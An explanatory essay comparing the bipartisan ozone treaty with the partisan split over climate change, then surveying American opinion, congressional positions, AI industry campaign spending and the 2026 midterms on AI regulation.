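DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said the theory that they deplete ozone was unproven and promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. Spray cans were the easiest use to give up, because cheap hydrocarbon gases or a simple pump could do the same job. Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975. Federal agencies began work on a national ban under President Ford, a Republican, and completed it in 1978 under President Carter, a Democrat.

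Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were harder to restrict in refrigeration, foam and industrial solvents. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered limiting these uses in 1980, producers and their customers formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it, and the Reagan administration let the idea lapse. In 1985 British scientists reported a steep springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. The following year, before anyone had established the cause, the Alliance and DuPont endorsed international limits. Environmentalists were suing the EPA to make it regulate CFCs, and American companies feared rules that would bind them but not their European competitors. A treaty would also create a market for substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply.

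DuPont still opposed drastic cuts in early March 1988, when its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify them. Within three weeks, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Commercial interest can explain why DuPont accepted limits in 1986, but the new evidence is the more likely reason for its sudden change in 1988.

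Reagan's officials disagreed about how to respond. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses, while the EPA and the State Department wanted large cuts in CFCs. Reagan sided with the two agencies. In September 1987 the United States and 23 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

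The two parties also agreed on domestic law. Guber recalls that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which covered ozone depletion, acid rain and urban smog, won 89 votes in the Senate and passed the House by 401 to 25. Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, cosponsored them in the House. In February 2015, by then a senator, he threw a snowball on the Senate floor to ridicule the idea that the planet was warming.

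### How the parties separated over climate

Global warming became national news in the summer of 1988, during the worst American drought in 50 years. President George H. W. Bush's administration opposed a treaty the next year, but almost a decade later voters had hardly divided by party. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) reports a survey of 688 adults just before President Clinton began a campaign for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, and a survey of another 725 after the negotiations ended that December. The table gives the answers of people who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans.

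| View | Before: Democrats | Before: Republicans | After: Democrats | After: Republicans | Change in partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world has probably been warming | 73% | 68% | 87% | 69% | 5 to 18 points |
| The world will warm in future | 75% | 66% | 77% | 55% | 9 to 22 points |
| The government should limit air pollution by US businesses | 88% | 84% | 94% | 80% | 4 to 14 points |
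| Countries receiving US aid should have to cut air pollution | 74% | 67% | 84% | 70% | 7 to 14 points |

Overall public opinion barely changed, so the totals alone would not have shown the partisan split. Each figure in the table is imprecise because strong partisans were only part of each sample, but the gap widened on all four questions.

*American Opinion on Global Warming*, an earlier Resources article on the same surveys, reports that the partisan gap on whether the world had been warming grew mostly among people who said they knew little or nothing about the subject, from 1 point to 20. Among those who said they knew a moderate amount or a lot, it grew only from 9 points to 11. One would expect this pattern if people were following elite cues.

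Gallup has asked since 1997 whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and the latest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | 12 points |
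| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 points |
| March 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

Democrats account for 30 points of the widening of the partisan gap since 1997 and Republicans for 20. In Kahan's example of a gap that grows without bias, Daphne and Rita both become more convinced, but real Republicans became less convinced while the scientific case was getting stronger. Some of this may be due to people changing parties, since Gallup interviews different people each year and doubters may have moved towards the Republicans.

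Opinion about the cause of warming has diverged as well. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults in which 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans thought the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. That gap has been at least 46 points in every such survey since 2016. Among Republicans, 48% of those under 30 said the federal government was doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

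### Cues from politicians

The 1997 surveys suggest that people may follow their own party's leaders, or may take support from the other party's leaders as a reason for doubt. Strong Democrats moved towards Clinton's position on whether the world had already warmed, while strong Republicans stayed where they were. Democrats hardly changed their views on whether it would warm in future, but Republicans moved away from Clinton's position.

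In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that the second reaction did much to turn Republicans against climate science. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into an annual measure of scepticism from 1986 to 2014 and a quarterly one from 2001. They used software to measure news content, including messages from politicians of each party. Cues from politicians, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. On this account, Democrats who spoke up for climate science in the news helped make it look like a Democratic cause.

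A correlation over time cannot establish this by itself. Democrats talk about climate most when they are trying to pass a law or a treaty, which is also when companies advertise against it and Republican politicians have most reason to object. To separate the effect of party cues from these other influences, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment in which they showed such cues to 3,000 Americans. But the participants were volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and reading a message once in a survey differs from hearing it for twenty years.

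*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler 2017) compared two scientific findings that many American conservatives doubt. Exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' scepticism about climate change but had no influence on their views of evolution. If general distrust of scientists explained both doubts, news exposure should have affected them about equally. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate as a party issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. The United States was also the only country studied where interest in politics predicted both conservatives' doubt and liberals' belief. In an experiment, Tesler found evidence that Americans would be less sceptical about human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it, but that a similar change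 among politicians would not reduce doubts about evolution.

The three kinds of comparison agree, which makes the case stronger than any one of them would alone. They also help to explain an apparent contradiction about knowledge. In 1997 the least informed people changed their views most, but charts that Tesler supplied for The Monkey Cage's *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011) showed better-educated liberals and conservatives further apart than less educated ones. A sudden national campaign may have reached people who had not thought about the subject, while between campaigns mainly attentive people kept hearing what their side believed.

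There is some evidence against a strong effect. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that party cues in realistic news reports barely changed most people's views on policy. A single speech by a senator is therefore unlikely to convert many voters, though small effects could add up over decades. Party cues may also affect beliefs about whether the world is warming differently from opinions about policy.

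### Organised doubt

The rival explanation is the now popular "Merchants of Doubt" account, described in an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research centre. In this account, conservative think tanks and industry groups spread misinformation or paid for it, and uncritical journalists passed it on to the public. *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states* traces the strategy to the 1980s, when the Reagan administration attacked environmental programmes directly and provoked a backlash. Opponents of regulation learned from the backlash to challenge the underlying science instead.

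There were organised efforts to create doubt. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* cites a count of 141 books promoting environmental scepticism between 1972 and 2005, 130 of them linked to conservative think tanks. It is harder to show how much these efforts changed public opinion.

Farrell (2015), in *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, mapped 4,556 people with ties to 164 organisations that promoted contrarian views. He identified the organisations that had received money from ExxonMobil or from foundations run by the Koch family, who own a large energy and industrial company. These organisations were more central, meaning they more often linked other parts of the network. The amount of money they had received made no significant difference.

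Farrell also collected 40,785 documents that the organisations had produced between 1993 and 2013, and compared them with news articles, presidential statements and speeches in Congress. The measure was cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A and B are lists of numbers that represent two texts. Suppose one text uses the word "cycle" three times and "tax" four times, and another uses "cycle" four times and "tax" three times. Multiplying the matching counts and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each list has a length of 5, the square root of 3² + 4², so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Texts with no words in common would score 0. Farrell's software also grouped words that tend to occur together, so that it could compare themes.

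The organisations' similarity to news coverage rose over the two decades, and was higher for those funded by ExxonMobil or the Kochs. In Farrell's fullest statistical model, the coefficient was 3.3 for funding (with a standard error of about 1), 4.3 for being a think tank and 8.0 for being an advocacy group, so the kind of organisation mattered more than the funding. Similarity to speeches in Congress did not grow noticeably.

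High similarity between texts is weak evidence of influence. A newspaper article that refutes a claim uses much the same words as the claim, and an organisation may write about what is already in the news. The result for Congress is also ambiguous because Farrell did not separate the parties' speeches, so the average could have hidden growing similarity in Republicans' speeches.

Farrell's *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change* (2016) examined what the documents contained. A World Economic Forum article (2015) reports that funded groups gave increasing attention to the idea that climate change is cyclical. DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, says they were also far more likely to argue that carbon dioxide is beneficial, but acknowledges that the companies may have chosen groups that already held these views. A later study, *Computer-assisted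 classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, looked for links between donors and particular claims but had only 14 observations.

An experiment gives better evidence that casting doubt can work. Bolsen and Druckman's *Do Partisanship and Politicization Undermine the Impact of Scientific Consensus* reports a July 2014 study that randomly assigned 1,329 Americans to five groups. People who read that 300 expert scientists had attributed climate change mainly to human activity were more likely to think scientists agreed than people who read nothing. The effect disappeared in a group that read the same finding after a warning that politics colours nearly all scientific work. Adding a statement that there was virtually no uncertainty, either before or after the warning, did not restore it.

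But the passage undermined belief in human-caused warming among less knowledgeable people in both parties, while knowledgeable Democrats resisted it. Doubt can therefore stop scientists from persuading the public, but it widens a partisan gap only if the parties respond to it differently, as they already did by 2014. Polls from 2008 to 2010 fit this pattern. During a recession and a vigorous campaign against climate legislation, belief that warming had begun fell 13 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats.

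News coverage from late 1997 fits poorly with the explanation that organised doubt made climate change partisan. Krosnick and colleagues found expressions of doubt about global warming in only 15% of newspaper stories and 8% of television stories, yet the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans opened during this period. Their count left out advertisements paid for by business groups, but on the news most people saw Clinton and Vice President Al Gore on one side and prominent Republicans on the other.

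That favours elite cues as the more direct cause of the division among voters, but it doesn't explain why Republican politicians took their position. Dunlap and colleagues describe fossil fuel companies, think tanks and conservative donors making scepticism normal among Republican politicians and activists. Their supporters could then have followed them, so organised doubt may have influenced voters mainly through politicians. Tesler's results cannot rule this out, because conservatives who follow the news closely hear from both politicians and think tanks.

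### The price of the remedy

Ozone depletion, like climate change, attracted organised doubters and signals from party leaders about which side to take. During the 1992 election campaign, President Bush mocked Gore as "Ozone Man". In 1995 Tom DeLay, the third-ranking Republican in the House, and John Doolittle, a California Republican, proposed bills to repeal or delay the phase-out of CFCs. A House subcommittee also held a hearing at which sceptics attacked the science. The bills failed, and no lasting partisan division followed. By then DuPont and its competitors were selling substitutes and did not want to return to CFCs.

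The most important difference between the two cases is probably that ozone-depleting chemicals had cheap replacements. Under the Montreal Protocol, people kept their refrigerators and deodorants and seldom noticed that the chemicals had changed. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and in 1997 nothing could replace them at a similar cost. Limits on fossil fuels would affect electricity bills, petrol prices and whole regions that depended on coal. In Krosnick and colleagues' surveys, the share of people willing to pay higher utility bills to reduce air pollution fell from 77% to 72% during the Kyoto debate.

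The number of producers mattered too, though perhaps less. Five companies made nearly all American CFCs, so a few executives could organise resistance to regulation, or end it by changing their minds. Some fossil fuel companies were just as large and well organised, but a coal company could not switch to a substitute as easily as DuPont could. And if one oil company had changed its position, the owners of thousands of mines, wells, power stations and factories would still have had the same reasons to object.

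The proposed remedy can also affect whether people believe in the problem. For *Solution Aversion* (2014), the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay had Americans read a prediction of rising temperatures together with a proposed response. When the response relied on the free market, 55% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as predicted. When it relied on government regulation, only 22% did. The proposed response made no such difference to Democrats. In another experiment, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins when the suggested remedy was looser gun laws, so the tendency is not limited to conservatives.

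This could explain why doubt about climate science appealed to people who disliked regulation, but it does not fully explain how the division began. Before Clinton's campaign, 84% of strong Republicans wanted the government to limit air pollution by businesses, though limits on pollution are more popular than limits on energy use. Senators of both parties disliked the proposed remedy. In July 1997 they had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from limits or seriously harmed the American economy, yet Democrats did not go on to reject the science. It may take politicians to turn dislike of a remedy into doubt about the problem. Republicans today do not reject every remedy either. Kennedy and Pula found that 54% of them supported American participation in international efforts on climate change, more than twice the share who thought humans were mainly responsible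 for it, though the question did not mention a price.

Timing complicates the comparison because Congress dealt with CFCs before the parties had moved so far apart on the environment in general. By 2013, the average scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gave to Democrats and Republicans in Congress differed by more than 70 points, according to Guber. A proposal to phase out CFCs might have met much more Republican resistance in the 2013 Congress than it did in 1987.

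A later vote comes close to testing this. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to extend the Montreal Protocol to them. American manufacturers had new substitutes ready and lobbied for approval. In September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. All 27 opponents were Republicans, so it still counts as a party unity vote, but few other climate measures have won so many Republican votes in recent years.

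## Artificial intelligence in American politics since 2023

In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a House Republican proposal to block most state and local artificial intelligence rules for ten years, a wider margin than in its vote on the Kigali Amendment. But when NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, sorted members of Congress by their views on AI in 2026, most Republicans were on one side and most Democrats on the other. Voters were less divided than their representatives, and the largest campaign funds gave money to both parties, so how partisan AI looks depends on whether one measures voters, politicians or campaign money.

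### Voters

Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said it did in June 2025. Republicans had previously been more concerned, but their share fell from 59% in 2023, while the Democratic share had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023. The parties matched in 2025 because Republican concern was falling as Democratic concern rose, which is poor evidence of lasting agreement.

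Surveys from 2026 suggest that the trends continued, although their questions differ from Pew's. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The table also uses YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The figures on jobs come from the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly survey of companies' reputations that The Washington Times (2026) covered in May.

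| Source and date of survey | View | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | 18 points |
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| The Washington Times, 2026 | Expect AI to harm their own job opportunities and wages | 40% | 32% | 8 points |
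| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | More anxious than hopeful about AI | 46% | 34% | 12 points |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 points |

In the invented poll about soil bacteria, the parties shared a worry but split over federal regulation. On AI, majorities of both parties want more regulation, and the parties differ at least as much over how worried they are as over whether they want it. People who agree on "more regulation" might disagree about any particular rule, but Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, reports that a July survey found strong support in both parties for two specific measures, a federal AI agency and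 government-designed tests.

Survey answers about trust in American regulation of AI partly reflect who is president. In March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, Pew found that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while 36% trusted the United States. Only a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

Opinions of AI companies give firmer evidence of change, because the Axios Harris poll rated some of the same companies in different years. The reputation score of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also moved in the same direction for Nvidia, Meta and X. The figures in the Washington Times fall well short of supporting its conclusion that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of such companies. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans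 said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

Neither party has yet won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. AI also remains a secondary issue for most people. Navigator Research found that 21% put it among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, up from 7% in December 2025, while 61% named inflation and the cost of living.

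Local officials from the two parties moved closer together on regulating AI between 2022 and 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which halved the partisan gap to 16 points. Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI on most questions, from surveillance to jobs. They differed more over policy, with Democrats more supportive of nearly every measure in the survey.

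### Congress

Congress started from a similar position. In 2024 the House leaders of both parties appointed an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Its report made 85 recommendations, and all 24 members endorsed them. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told NOTUS that there had been "a real bipartisan push to do something".

The 2025 preemption vote is weaker evidence of this cooperation than its margin suggests. House Republicans had written the proposal, and the House had already passed it. So many people then condemned it that, in NOTUS's judgment, Senate Republicans had little choice but to oppose it. Senators could also vote against a ten-year ban on state rules for different reasons. Some wanted strict state laws, while others may have objected to Washington overruling the states or wanted Congress to write federal rules first. The vote therefore shows that almost no senator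 would defend the proposal, but it is little guide to what they wanted instead.

The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. The law bars people from publishing intimate images of someone without that person's consent, including images made with AI. Such votes are unusual when most roll calls divide the parties, but Congress has voted on few AI bills. In late September 2026, the only AI measure that could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

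Because there were few roll-call votes, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS looked for public statements and proposed bills from as many members as possible. Mathur found enough to classify 256 members, including 134 Democrats and 118 Republicans, as generally positive towards AI, generally critical or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the other party's usual position.

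Mathur calls the method "inherently subjective". Someone who had proposed safeguards was likely to be counted as critical, and someone who had called for deregulation was likely to be counted as positive, though a person can want both safety tests and faster permits for power lines. The survey leaves out more than half of Congress, and members who have said little about AI may be less partisan than those who have said more.

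Mathur also emailed every member to check the labels. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and worried press officers for Democrats began calling to say that "critical" was too simple. As a result, about a dozen Democrats, roughly 9% of those in the survey, moved to the mixed group. Without these changes, the critical share of Democrats would have been close to 70%. Dave Min of California, for example, had warned at a public meeting that AI might lead to "a revolution", but sent NOTUS a statement that also praised its exciting innovation. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member listed as more positive. Politicians may have had good reasons for these corrections, but they also knew that AI companies were spending heavily on the coming elections.

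Newsweek scored members of Congress on separate AI issues, from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a booster, and found that the gap between the parties varied by issue. In Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026), the clearest gap is on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. On national security, which includes competition with China, Republicans averaged 4.4 and Democrats 3.9, according to Newsroom America's *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026). Some of the partisan division that NOTUS found may therefore be about data centres, which a single label for "AI" cannot separate from other issues.

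The findings of both surveys are compatible with cooperation between the parties. In 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would set some national safety guidelines and preempt state regulation of AI developers. NOTUS expected the bill to struggle to win support from both parties.

### Are voters following their leaders?

If voters take cues from politicians, as they seem to have done on climate change, the partisan gap on AI should widen now that leaders have taken sides. President Trump gave supporters a plain signal in a post, quoted in The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, that described data centres as producing "LIQUID GOLD" and warned that "Radical Left Dumocrats" could cause the country to lose them, and AI, to China. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that the president's hands-off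 approach had set Congress back, though Trump later signed an order adding some oversight of AI companies.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how party cues affect attitudes to AI. The research on elite cues that Hatz and colleagues cite concerns other polarised issues. Researchers could test the effect directly and fairly simply by showing voters the same proposed safety rule, telling a randomly chosen third that Trump supports it and another third that Democratic leaders do, and comparing both groups with the remaining third, who hear nothing about its supporters.

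Without such a test, the surveys can be interpreted in more than one way. Republicans may have become less worried because Trump told them AI was good for the country. They may also be more comfortable with any technology while their own party oversees it, in which case the gap could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

Trump has not persuaded most Republicans about data centres. NOTUS reports that most voters in both parties oppose having them nearby, and a Gallup poll cited by Rouhandeh found that seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area. People may need fewer cues from party leaders to form an opinion on a project that could raise their own electricity bill than on a distant danger.

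### Who paid for the campaigns

AI companies copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry, as Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. In 2024, a crypto super PAC called Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars to attack candidates who wanted strict regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

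Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not have to name their donors. The total includes money that OpenAI's leaders and Anthropic, a rival developer, spent on opposing campaigns.

Leading the Future, the largest network, began in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

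Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic researchers and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to a related non-profit but, Sledge reports, has barred it from spending the company's donations on elections. Two newer groups that also favour regulation concentrate on defeating candidates they regard as too close to the industry. The table relies mainly on *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a Higher Ground Institute guide.

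| Network | Who is behind it | Which party's candidates it backed or opposed | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors and OpenAI's president | Backed both | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic's executives and researchers | Backed both | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
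| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and unions of teachers and professors | Opposed mainly Republicans | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | Opposed only Republicans | All six targets lost |

Federal filings up to 6 November, which the news site Transformer collected and Gage cites, show $72.3 million in spending by AI super PACs. Groups that want regulation spent $44.4 million of this, and groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Few people expected the industry's side to be outspent when Leading the Future announced a fund of about $100 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million from another tracker, so the figures are approximate.

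The industry's spending leaned Republican without being partisan. Rouhandeh's figures from late October show $18.5 million spent on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups sceptical of AI were much more one-sided in their attacks, having spent $9 million against Republicans and less than $1 million against Democrats.

The AI industry backed both parties, but its advertisements were still partisan and could reinforce the division between the parties. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future praised Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, another advertisement funded by AI money promoted a Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior".

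The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law, was a candidate. Sledge calculates that the two big networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Bores was the candidate Leading the Future most wanted to defeat, and he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and agreed with much of what Bores had said. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

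### Reading the midterm results

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and took more than 40 House seats from the Republicans. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats would probably hold 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. A win that large makes almost any group that opposed Republicans look effective.

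All 11 targets of the two groups that set out to punish the industry's allies lost. The targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans, because Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, was on both lists. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing without the groups' opposition, an invented but not absurd figure for a vulnerable Republican that year, all nine would lose about 39% of the time, assuming the races were independent. In practice, a national swing affects every race at once, which makes it more likely that all nine would lose.

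Husted's defeat also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one kind of campaign spending. Tomorrow Together planned $2.5 million in advertisements against Husted and a Kansas senator, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Husted's Democratic opponent out of the Senate. The AI groups made defeating Husted a priority even though he had sponsored a bill to stop data centres from raising other people's electricity bills.

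Public First offers a better comparison because it backed candidates of both parties for the same reason. Its Democrats won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, while its Republicans lost in Alabama, Florida and Texas, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception. If AI safety had decided these races, the Republicans would probably have done better. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, a Republican supported by Public First. Party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI dispute a candidate's backers were on.

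High win rates also mean little because, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), industry super PACs spread small sums across safe seats, which improves their records and earns them gratitude from future members of Congress. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Its largest competitive bet was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, a state where Democrats had rarely had much hope of winning. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

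In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) caution in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people named other factors, including government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Hashim also doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local contests.

The local ballot measures are easier to interpret because voters were choosing a policy rather than a party. Voters in ten states went against the data centre industry in 40 of 41 measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These results would be very hard to get without many Republican votes. They are weak evidence about the country as a whole, however, because measures reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. The measures also concerned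 land, water and electricity more than the behaviour of AI models.

### What people mean by "AI"

Political debate about AI covers several issues, and the parties do not divide the same way on each. Catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control, has so far caused less partisan conflict than one might expect. The AP-NORC poll found that similar shares of both parties said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority. In November 2026, Amram (2026) counted 42 members of the next Senate and 120 of the next House who had made statements taking the danger seriously, in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, did the initial grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. The totals do not prove bipartisan concern, because they are not broken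 down by party and all 42 senators could belong to the 56-member Democratic caucus.

Concerns about children and jobs also cross party lines. Senators such as Josh Hawley of Missouri and governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida belong to a religious and populist part of the right that The American Conservative calls the Skeptics. They want to limit children's access to chatbots and fear that AI will do to office workers what globalisation did to factory towns. Similar shares of Democratic and Republican voters want the government to protect workers. But the Skeptics' proposals on jobs tend to be vague, because intervening in the labour market is awkward for Republicans. A smaller group of optimists, including Andreessen and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, wants to build AI as fast as possible. Most elected Republicans stand between these groups and usually side with business.

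Republicans disagree about how to compete with China. Most want the United States to stay ahead, and they often cite this as a reason to avoid strict rules. Sacks and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, support selling advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, but conservative research institutes that are otherwise friendly to AI oppose it. Democrats in Congress score almost as high as Republicans on Newsweek's measure of national security. Voters in the two parties are further apart on how much competition with other countries should matter and on protecting the environment.

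Data centres produce the widest partisan gap in Congress, but they also divide each party. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* reports that New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year moratorium on them, the first by any state. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, had wanted three years and toured the state to press for more. On the right, a group called Humans First, led by a Tea Party veteran, organised protests against data centres and urged Republicans to stop ignoring the issue. People close to the White House said the group had no influence there. Conservative news outlets disowned it and critics accused it of being a front for the left, a common way for parties to discipline members who break ranks.

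News stories often combine these subjects, and some polls do too. In Sledge's article, a campaigner presents land use, employment and human extinction as a single grievance, saying that companies underestimated how much the public hates data centres and AI systems that might "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". The exit poll asked about AI and data centres in one question. Navigator Research listed "safety and security" as one concern, covering scams, cyberattacks and AI threatening humanity, and 44% of respondents chose it as one of their top two. It is impossible to tell from that figure how many were thinking of extinction.

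Labels for organisations can be just as misleading. Gage lists Alliance for a Better Future, which spent money on Republican Senate candidates, among the industry's allies. The American Conservative describes the same group as socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers, Brad Littlejohn, complaining that AI was already harming children, workers and communities. These are individual examples, and showing how common such misleading labels are would require a word count across thousands of articles, like those for COVID-19 and climate change. But people who read about AI mainly in stories about data centres may come to see safety tests for AI models as part of the same partisan dispute.

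### Anthropic and the split among safety advocates

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. The company asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026).

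The dispute concerned what a customer may do with a product, and progressives and libertarians in Congress share the worry about surveillance. But it put the company most closely associated with AI safety in open conflict with a Republican president. Even so, the partisan gap in views of Anthropic was only 1 point in the Axios Harris poll, and the company ranked 15th of 100 for reputation, far above OpenAI at 68th. The poll had never included Anthropic before, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. In September, after the poll, Trump's allies began a new campaign against Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

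Safety advocates disagree among themselves about companies like Anthropic. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe some as wanting to persuade all developers to stop making AI more capable, and others as wanting to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. Advocates who think a halt is unattainable have reason to prefer that a careful company lead, but those who think a halt is possible may see that company as another competitor in a dangerous race, though one that can more easily defend taking part. The disagreement affects politics because Anthropic's money and staff support much of the campaign for regulation, and advocates who want the company to stop may not want to depend on it.

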